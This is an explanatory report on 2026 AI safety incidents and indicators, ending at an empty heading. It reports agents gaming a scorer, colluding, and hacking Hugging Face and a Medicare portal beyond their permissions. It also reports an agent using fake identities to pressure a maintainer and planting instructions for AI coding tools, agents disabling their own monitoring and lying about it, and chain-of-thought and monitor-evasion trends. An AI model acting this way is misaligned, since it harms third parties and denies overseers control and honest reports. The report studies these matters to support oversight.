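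Mythos 5 misbehaved most often in both UK AISI's test and Siren, followed by Mythos 5.1 and then Opus 5.5, but the sizes of the gaps differed widely. Mythos 5 misbehaved about twice as often as Mythos 5.1 in Siren, and 200 times as often in UK AISI's test. A crossing rate can therefore help predict which of two models is riskier, but not how many incidents either will cause.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Anthropic thinks training models to respect boundaries may have helped, but newer Claude models also recognise alignment tests more often. Instructions make a large difference. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits and told agents to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. With two further safeguards, unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models.

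### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other route. Most of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

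ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution because the programs cannot be broken in the specified way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.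 Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scoring worked. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected passwords and keys. Over the following week, agents gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's scoring program never checked how an agent had obtained its flag and would have accepted the flags they already had.

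METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scoring program, more than to steal solutions. The reasoning of the agents that joined showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some other agents read the messages, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and took no part. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of commands, though every case it found was a small and obvious trial. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

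METR's conclusions about motive are based mostly on the agents' written reasoning. Its investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the research model to see what it would do under other conditions.

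### The attack on a software maintainer

UK AISI's own incident began with a similar task, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The Institute ran this challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

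UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to other people and planted instructions meant to mislead their AI coding tools. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, but in several of these cases it credits human vigilance more than any technical barrier.

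UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. A count of sandbox escapes would leave out this incident, one of the most serious of the year.

UK AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. This error only partly explains the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

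In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a fictional part of the exercise. To find out whether an honest mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the situation and edited the agent's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

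The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and all of them supported the conclusion that let it continue. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. The researchers think the bias probably comes from a drive to finish assigned tasks, but they had no details of the model's training and call their evidence indirect.

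The incident also allows a rough check on the simulated test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of 35 runs, or 3%. Mythos 5's rate was about seven times as high, close to the ratio of 60% to 7% in the 100 simulated challenges. UK AISI modelled those challenges on the incident, so the agreement doesn't prove that the test can predict anything new. But it suggests that simulations can reproduce differences between models seen with real targets.

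### Dangerous tendencies or stubborn problem-solving

One reading of these incidents is that the agents were trying to finish their tasks, as developers train them to do, and that the testers had given them impossible tasks and weak barriers. Every investigation traced the behaviour back to the task. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a job. It also found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. If this reading is right, solvable tasks,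 explicit rules and secure sandboxes would prevent most such incidents.

The other reading is that the incidents revealed dangerous tendencies that better security merely hides. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents recognised that they were out of bounds but continued, and they pressured others to help. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack in UK AISI's simulations, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other models that held back mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Practical obstacles will stop fewer agents as models become more capable.

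The evidence on motive favours the first reading, since no investigator found an agent pursuing a goal unrelated to any task. This is only partly reassuring. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents abandoned their own tasks and gathered passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. An agent that deceives people to finish a job is also hard to control while the job lasts.

Evaluators could test these readings by rerunning the incidents with solvable tasks, explicit rules and an easy way for agents to report that they are stuck. If poor conditions caused the behaviour, it should almost disappear, and whatever remains would measure the tendency. Siren provides part of the answer, since the newest Claude models still tried to reach outside their environments in up to about 2% of scenarios when given clear instructions. Although that rate is low for a single task, it is high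 for a company that runs millions of them.

### What keeps running after the task

Both incidents show that an agent's work can persist without the agent copying itself. Some agents in the ExploitGym test set up signals to send information to the others after their own runs ended. OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier message board in early July when it rebuilt the system that hosted it, and agents created a new one the day the rebuild finished. In UK AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

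A replication test would not detect any of this. Developers could measure it by checking, a day after each run ends, whether any account, password, program or message the agent created is still active. The share of runs that leave something active would be a simple indicator that developers could collect from ordinary work, without waiting for a serious incident.

### Turning incidents into an indicator

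Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases show that the problem exists, but not whether it is growing. Measuring growth requires a definition of an incident, a denominator and a duty to report.

The definition has to specify which unit to count. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had put the number of attacking agents at one or two. The attack could count as one incident, as 700 agents that attacked, or as 1,200 that took part in the unauthorised communication. UK AISI's case could likewise count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Any of these units can work if everyone uses the same one along with a severity scale. Without that scale, an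 attack by 700 agents counts the same as one agent reading a file it shouldn't.

The choice of denominator can change a rate by a factor of thousands. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or 1 in 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity, which gives a rate of 1 in 120 million.

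The smaller set is the more informative denominator because it is closer to the number of runs in which an agent could have crossed a boundary. The larger set helps show that the search was thorough. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are better evidence of one faulty set-up than of how often Claude misbehaves in general.

A low rate can also mean many events. When Anthropic monitored the model Mythos 5.1, it found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and this misbehaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task. In a billion completions, a rate of 0.01% would amount to 100,000 cases.

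Public reports of misbehaviour don't include how often agents were used, so they can't give a rate. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which documented nearly 700 real-world cases of AI systems acting against their users' orders. Reports increased fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. If the use of agents had tripled in that time, reports per use would have risen only by a factor of about 1.7. If people had also become more likely to report misbehaviour, the true rate might not have risen at all.

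A duty to report matters because voluntary reporting penalises the companies that search hardest for incidents. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched, and a company that didn't search would have had nothing to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. To make their counts comparable, companies would also have to report how many transcripts they searched and what share of incidents they likely missed. They could estimate that share by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many the search misses.

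Serious incidents are too rare to show a trend quickly, even if all of them are reported. A company that averages four a quarter will have eight or more in about one quarter in twenty by chance alone. The count varies even more when incidents share a cause, as Anthropic's four did. Minor violations are far more common and can reveal a change sooner. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed their environment for hidden files and ways around their limits, and had communicated without permission, increasingly often. Both rates had been rising before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI measured them only afterwards.

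## How much of what AI agents do can monitors catch?

Companies use monitors to catch violations while agents are still working and to block actions before they cause harm. Monitorability is the degree to which monitors can catch an AI system's unwanted behaviour. When the UK AI Security Institute tests new models before release, it tracks the properties that make them monitorable. The results, published on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), show that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

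In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. *Loss of Oversight* warned that the foundations of that oversight could erode. Taylor personally thought oversight was "pretty decent" at the time, because people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad, but he added that catching them might be unusually easy at that point.

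Researchers track four quantities to see whether oversight will keep working.

| Quantity | How testers measure it | Why a rise weakens oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten reasoning | Difficulty of the problems a model solves without writing out its steps | More planning can happen where no monitor can read it |
| Control over reasoning | How well a model keeps something out of its chain of thought when told to | The text may lack what a monitor needs |
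| Monitor evasion rate | Share of unwanted acts in a defined test that raise no alarm | More misbehaviour goes unnoticed |
| Evaluation awareness | Share of runs in which a model considers that it may be in a test | Test results become a poorer guide to real use |

Only the evasion rate directly measures the misbehaviour that monitors miss. A model's abilities to reason without writing the steps down and to control its reasoning are closer to leading indicators, because a model can have them before it uses them to hide something.

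### Misses and false alarms

A monitor that flagged every action would miss nothing, but it would be useless. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, combines both kinds of error in a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of acceptable behaviour that it lets pass. For example, a monitor that flags 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable behaviour scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

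False alarms matter more in practice than this score suggests, because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 runs in a million involve misbehaviour. The monitor in the example would catch 90 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so people would have to check more than 550 alarms for each real case they found. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, they would have to check about 12. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more misbehaviour, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

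Both rates depend on the monitor as well as the agent. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. If evaluators keep the same monitor for years, new agents will seem harder to monitor partly because the monitor is out of date. If they upgrade it every time, better monitors may hide a decline in the agents' monitorability. Evaluators could separate the two effects by testing each new agent with both an old monitor and the best current one. Outsiders can repeat much of OpenAI's work because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score.

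Some of OpenAI's tests don't involve harmful acts. In one type, researchers slightly change a question so that the model changes its answer, then check whether its chain of thought reveals the reason. A good result shows that the written reasoning is informative, but not that a monitor would recognise sabotage.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

If a task takes more reasoning than a model can do without writing, the model has to write some of that reasoning down, where a monitor can read it. The hardest problem a model can solve without writing therefore gives a rough idea of how much planning a monitor could miss.

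UK AISI uses mathematics problems to measure how well models reason without writing out their steps. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems this way. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without visible reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

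*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test on a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved almost all of the tasks. Even 8 minutes is more than the researchers had expected by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

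Astra improved most clearly on tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Planning also requires this kind of reasoning, so the improvement matters more for oversight than better recall of facts would. However, 40 minutes of competition mathematics may not be equivalent to 40 minutes of planning an unauthorised act. Mathematics problems are compact and familiar from training, whereas an agent in a real computer network has to respond to what it finds there.

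### Control over what the reasoning shows

A model could also write out its reasoning but omit the part that would raise an alarm. Researchers can't easily measure this directly, because current models seem to have little reason to do it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* instead tests whether models working on real tasks comply when told what their reasoning can or cannot contain. A model that can't control its reasoning when asked probably can't do so secretly either.

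Early in 2026, OpenAI called models' ability to leave specified content out of their reasoning surprisingly low, and saw this as good news for monitoring. By December, the Institute found that recent models were better at this. They still had trouble when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

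Longer reasoning gives a monitor more chances to catch a model hiding something. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of revealing it in each 1,000 words, independent of the rest. It would get through 1,000 words without revealing it 95% of the time, but 30,000 words only 21% of the time. If the chance fell to 1% per 1,000 words, it would get through 30,000 words 74% of the time. A modest improvement in the model's control over its reasoning could therefore remove much of the protection that long reasoning provides.

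A model that can do more of a task without writing out its reasoning needs to write less, and shorter text is easier for the model to control. Together, the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control what it writes could weaken monitoring more than either trend suggests on its own.

### Escapes that raised no alarm

The Institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. This tests whether models can escape when told to, while Anthropic's Siren test counts how often agents leave a sandbox unasked. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

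The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. At these rates, the model would refuse in 640 of 1,000 runs, make an attempt in the other 360 and escape unnoticed in 162, which is 45% of attempts but about 16% of all runs.

| Denominator | Runs out of 1,000 | Unnoticed escapes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 16% |
| Runs with an attempt | 360 | 45% |
| Runs with a successful escape | 162 to 360 | 45% to 100% |

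The 16% figure is an estimate of how often an instruction to escape leads to an unnoticed escape, so it is the relevant figure if the worry is that somebody will give an agent such an instruction. The 45% figure is the better guide for an agent that has already begun to act. The bottom row shows the monitor's performance on successful escapes alone. The monitor would have missed 45% of these escapes if every attempt had succeeded, and 90% if only half had.

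The choice of denominator can also hide a trend. If an earlier model had never refused and had escaped unnoticed in 15% of its attempts, its rate over all runs would also be 15%. Mythos 5.2's 16% would then look like almost no change, although the success rate per attempt had tripled. The frequent refusals are a safeguard, but they depend on the model's training and on how people word the request. Evaluators should publish the refusal rate and the success rate per attempt separately, because either can change without the other.

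The 45% figure applies only to a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. The newest model in the test, which the Institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. That rate is well above those of the earlier models but below that of Mythos 5.2, so the rate doesn't rise with every new model.

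The number of attempts also affects how reliable the 45% is. If the Institute had run the test 100 times, that figure would come from only 36 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and DERWENT could then be due to chance.

### When a model suspects a test

In the Institute's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. The model may have considered this without believing it, and may behave the same way regardless. But if suspicion does affect its behaviour, nearly all the results could differ from how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is what people want to know.

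The observed rate of misbehaviour is a weighted average:

observed rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model considers that it may be in a test, *r*₁ is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *r*₂ is its rate in the rest. With *a* at 96%, a test of 1,000 runs includes only 40 without any sign of suspicion. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 1,000, 40 runs are too few to rule out a misbehaviour rate of about 7% when it suspects nothing. Those 40 runs may also be unusual in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

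A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks somebody is checking, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer, it reasoned that its target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation, because the model may also mistake real people for part of a simulation. Good behaviour from a suspicious model is weaker evidence, since the model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

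According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulations of that incident, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree over whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test.

Models may also respond to the monitor itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

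Evaluators could make the 96% more informative by also measuring how often a model raises the possibility of a test during real work, such as fixing a customer's software. If it does so just as often there, it may simply have a habit of raising it. A large gap would show that the model can tell tests from real work, and its test results would deserve less trust.

### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

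Much of the decline seems to come from the same work that makes models more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how different stages of development at OpenAI affect unwritten reasoning and control over reasoning.

Unwritten reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and lowering it is the main aim of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. A developer therefore can't easily prevent unwritten reasoning from improving without giving up some of the gain in capability. Some changes to a model's architecture, the design of its network, also improved unwritten reasoning.

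Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its own reasoning. This weakens a reassuring result from early 2026, when OpenAI found that larger models had more control but that control declined quickly with more training after the initial stage. The effect may depend on the kind of training, so developers can't assume that more training will keep a model's reasoning honest.

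Wang and colleagues call both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can plan without writing might still write its plans down. Even so, they conclude that the chain of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

New architectures could speed up the decline. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns about designs in which models do more of their reasoning, or communicate with one another, in internal numbers instead of text. It wants companies to regularly report how much their architectures allow this, and to have outsiders verify the reports.

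Developers can avoid some other causes, such as rewarding a model for what its chain of thought looks like, which may teach it to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI aims not to do this, but found that it had accidentally done so with several models. It concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

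### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents could simply have been too persistent, which it called "benign", but that it had no satisfying explanation.

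Both cases come from real work inside a company, so they are better evidence than a simulation that such behaviour can happen, but they do not show how often it does. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their records and weaken monitoring, but that their reasoning remained transparent and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with it.

These cases reveal a gap in the usual way of scoring monitors, which assumes that the monitor sees every run. The share of misbehaviour that a company catches is closer to

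share caught = coverage × catch rate

where coverage is the share of misbehaviour that takes place while a working monitor is watching. A monitor that catches 90% of what it sees, with coverage of 80%, catches 72% overall. Misbehaviour may also be more common where coverage is missing, if the agent caused the gap. A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, which looks the same as good behaviour, so a company needs a separate check that its monitors are still running. The false denial is a reason not to rely on asking the agent.

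### How far to rely on written reasoning

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, so the most complicated plans may stay visible longest. The Institute considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. The Institute also reports that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

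The objection is that developers are relying on a safeguard they expect to weaken. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and safety organisations, had already called the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile. OpenAI then reported a decrease in monitorability for Astra, meaning that its chain of thought contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup, and that reading the chain of thought will very probably be inadequate for its current purpose within a year. Shortly before Astra's release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as The Stack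 reported.

Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor without hiding anything. Järviniemi and colleagues think invalid justifications like those of Mythos 5 could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted such a justification would see the attack but not flag it.

An alarm from a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning is still strong evidence of misbehaviour, but the lack of an alarm is becoming weaker evidence that the agent behaved well. Suppose that 1% of runs involve misbehaviour and, for simplicity, that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of the misbehaviour, about 1 in 1,000 of the runs without an alarm involves misbehaviour. If it catches only half, about 1 in 200 does.

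A drop in recorded violations may also mean that monitors are missing more, which complicates the hopeful possibility, raised in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that models are getting safer while they get harder to monitor. If a monitor's catch rate fell from 85% to 55%, a company would record 35% fewer violations even if its agents behaved as before. To tell whether the agents or the monitor changed, the company has to keep measuring the catch rate on planted cases, as it would for a search of old transcripts. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. Testing monitors on each new model, with and without access to its reasoning, would show how much the written reasoning still helps, and a shrinking difference would warn developers that they need another way to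 monitor.

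## How long does it take to notice, stop and report a misbehaving AI system?

An alarm helps only if people can act on it before the damage occurs. Control latency is the time from when an AI system starts an unwanted act to when people stop it. Two incidents in 2026 left enough dated records to measure delays of this kind. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, and another 29 days to tell the government. In the other incident, agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board for about a month, and the public learned of it 74 days after most of the activity ended.

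### Adding up the delays

Control latency has three parts:

control latency = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

Detection ends when a monitor flags a problem or a person notices one. Somebody with authority then has to work out what is happening and choose a response. Stopping means carrying out that response, for instance by ending the agent's run, cancelling its passwords and cutting its network connection.

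Two intervals after the act ends also matter. The people affected can't repair the weakness that the agent used until the developer tells them, and until institutions change their rules, the same thing can happen again.

The term "control latency" isn't standard. Computer security teams track dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices, and the average times they take to detect and contain an attack. An AI company usually runs the computers its agents work on and keeps their logs, so it should be able to find and stop a misbehaving agent faster than a business can find an unknown intruder. But agents work quickly, so they can do more damage in each minute of delay.

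The next table uses invented numbers. Each agent takes 30 actions a minute, and the company needs an hour to stop it.

| Stage | Delay | Actions by 1 agent | Actions by 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 minutes | 600 | 300,000 |
| Decide | 30 minutes | 900 | 450,000 |
| Stop | 10 minutes | 300 | 150,000 |
| Total | 60 minutes | 1,800 | 900,000 |

If 1 action in 1,000 did lasting harm, a single agent would take about 2 harmful actions in the hour and the 500 agents would take 900. To limit the 500 agents to 1,800 actions in total, the company would have to stop all of them within about 7 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm and reach a decision that fast. The company would have to decide beforehand when software may shut agents down automatically, and accept that this will sometimes interrupt useful work. Doubling the agents' speed has the same effect as doubling their number, so a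 one-hour delay allows more harm with each such increase.

Delay matters even more if the activity spreads. If one agent starts and the number of agents doubles every 10 minutes, they take about 27,000 actions in the hour instead of 1,800. Cutting the latency to 30 minutes would prevent 89% of those actions, compared with half if the activity were steady.

### Blocking an action before it runs

A monitor can also check each action before it happens and block the harmful ones. The damage then depends on how many harmful actions the monitor misses, and much less on how quickly people react. Reviewing actions afterwards can only limit further harm. If an agent has already published private data, even a very fast reviewer can't make the data private again.

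Blocking harmful actions requires checking each action before it runs, which slows down the harmless ones too. If an agent takes 30 actions a minute, a two-second check on each would halve its speed, and each false alarm would halt legitimate work. Companies therefore have a reason to check only risky-looking actions in advance, such as contacting an outside website, and to review the rest later.

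Control latency still matters for harmful actions that the first check misses. In the invented example, blocking 90% of harmful actions would reduce the 500 agents' total from 900 harmful actions to 90. Cutting the latency from 60 minutes to 6 would have the same effect, and doing both would leave 9.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved both public and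 non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack in July. That review found the breach, and there is no sign that any alarm had gone off in June.

Control latency is undefined here because nobody stopped the agent. The break-in apparently lasted about an hour and ended on its own. A company that measured only the acts its staff interrupted would omit this case, although this kind of case should worry it most.

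On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to validate it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

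OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, so the direct harm seems small. But the weakness was still there when Services Australia confirmed it 88 days after the agent found it, and someone else could have exploited it in the meantime.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full report, and now accepts that it should have told them its early findings first. One reason to wait is that an early warning may be wrong. Another is that a public warning may lead attackers to a weakness before anyone has repaired it, but a private warning avoids this. The five-paragraph email OpenAI eventually sent was enough for Services Australia to confirm the weakness within five days.

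ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. Faster disclosure could have saved up to four weeks, faster detection nearly eight, and better handling of the email inside the government about one more.

### The message board on a German wiki

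DseWiki, a site for German-speaking software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents first wrote to it on 24 May and eventually made about 17,000 posts. The agents were working on timed web research tasks and used the site to share answers with one another.

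On 2 June, a volunteer moderator noticed what looked like spam and started deleting it, according to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Some of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose a name like that. The moderator could delete pages but could not stop the agents. Detection by an outsider shortens control latency only if the news reaches somebody who can stop the system.

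The delay did much more harm from 16 June, when activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. If OpenAI had stopped the agents within two weeks of the moderator's first clean-up, it would have prevented roughly three quarters of all posts. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and the agents responded by making backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ".

Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, whose browsing looked human, first appeared on the wiki on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day. This suggests that OpenAI's staff found the agents and shut them down, and Willison also presumes that OpenAI stopped them. If so, control latency was 29 days, nearly all of it spent on detection. A final burst of edits on another topic followed on 1 and 2 July, so either the shutdown was incomplete or other agents had found the site.

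Accounts of when OpenAI learned of the activity are hard to reconcile. Anonymous sources told Reuters in early September that officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed until outside researchers went looking in late August. That claim overlooks the moderator's deletions, which the same article describes, and fits poorly with the June visits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, points out that OpenAI's statement gave no date.

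The date OpenAI learned of the activity determines whether detection or disclosure caused more of the delay. The public learned of it on 4 September, 103 days after the first post. If OpenAI knew on 21 June, detection took 28 days and disclosure took 75, so a duty to report would have helped most. If it learned only in early August, detection took about 70 days and disclosure about 30, so better monitoring would have helped more.

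| Time since the act began | Medicare portal | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Up to 54 days (OpenAI) | 9 days (moderator) |
| OpenAI notices | Up to 54 days | 28 days if its June visitors recognised the agents, otherwise unknown |
| Main activity ends | About an hour | 29 days |
| OpenAI tells those affected | 83 days | Unknown |
| Public learns | Up to 97 days | 103 days |

OpenAI acknowledged the incident a day after the researchers' report. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be covered in research publications. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack through its ordinary procedure for security incidents, and the public heard about it the next day, SiliconANGLE reports. Disclosure therefore seems to have depended more on how the company classified an incident than on how long the investigation took.

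### Incidents that outsiders found

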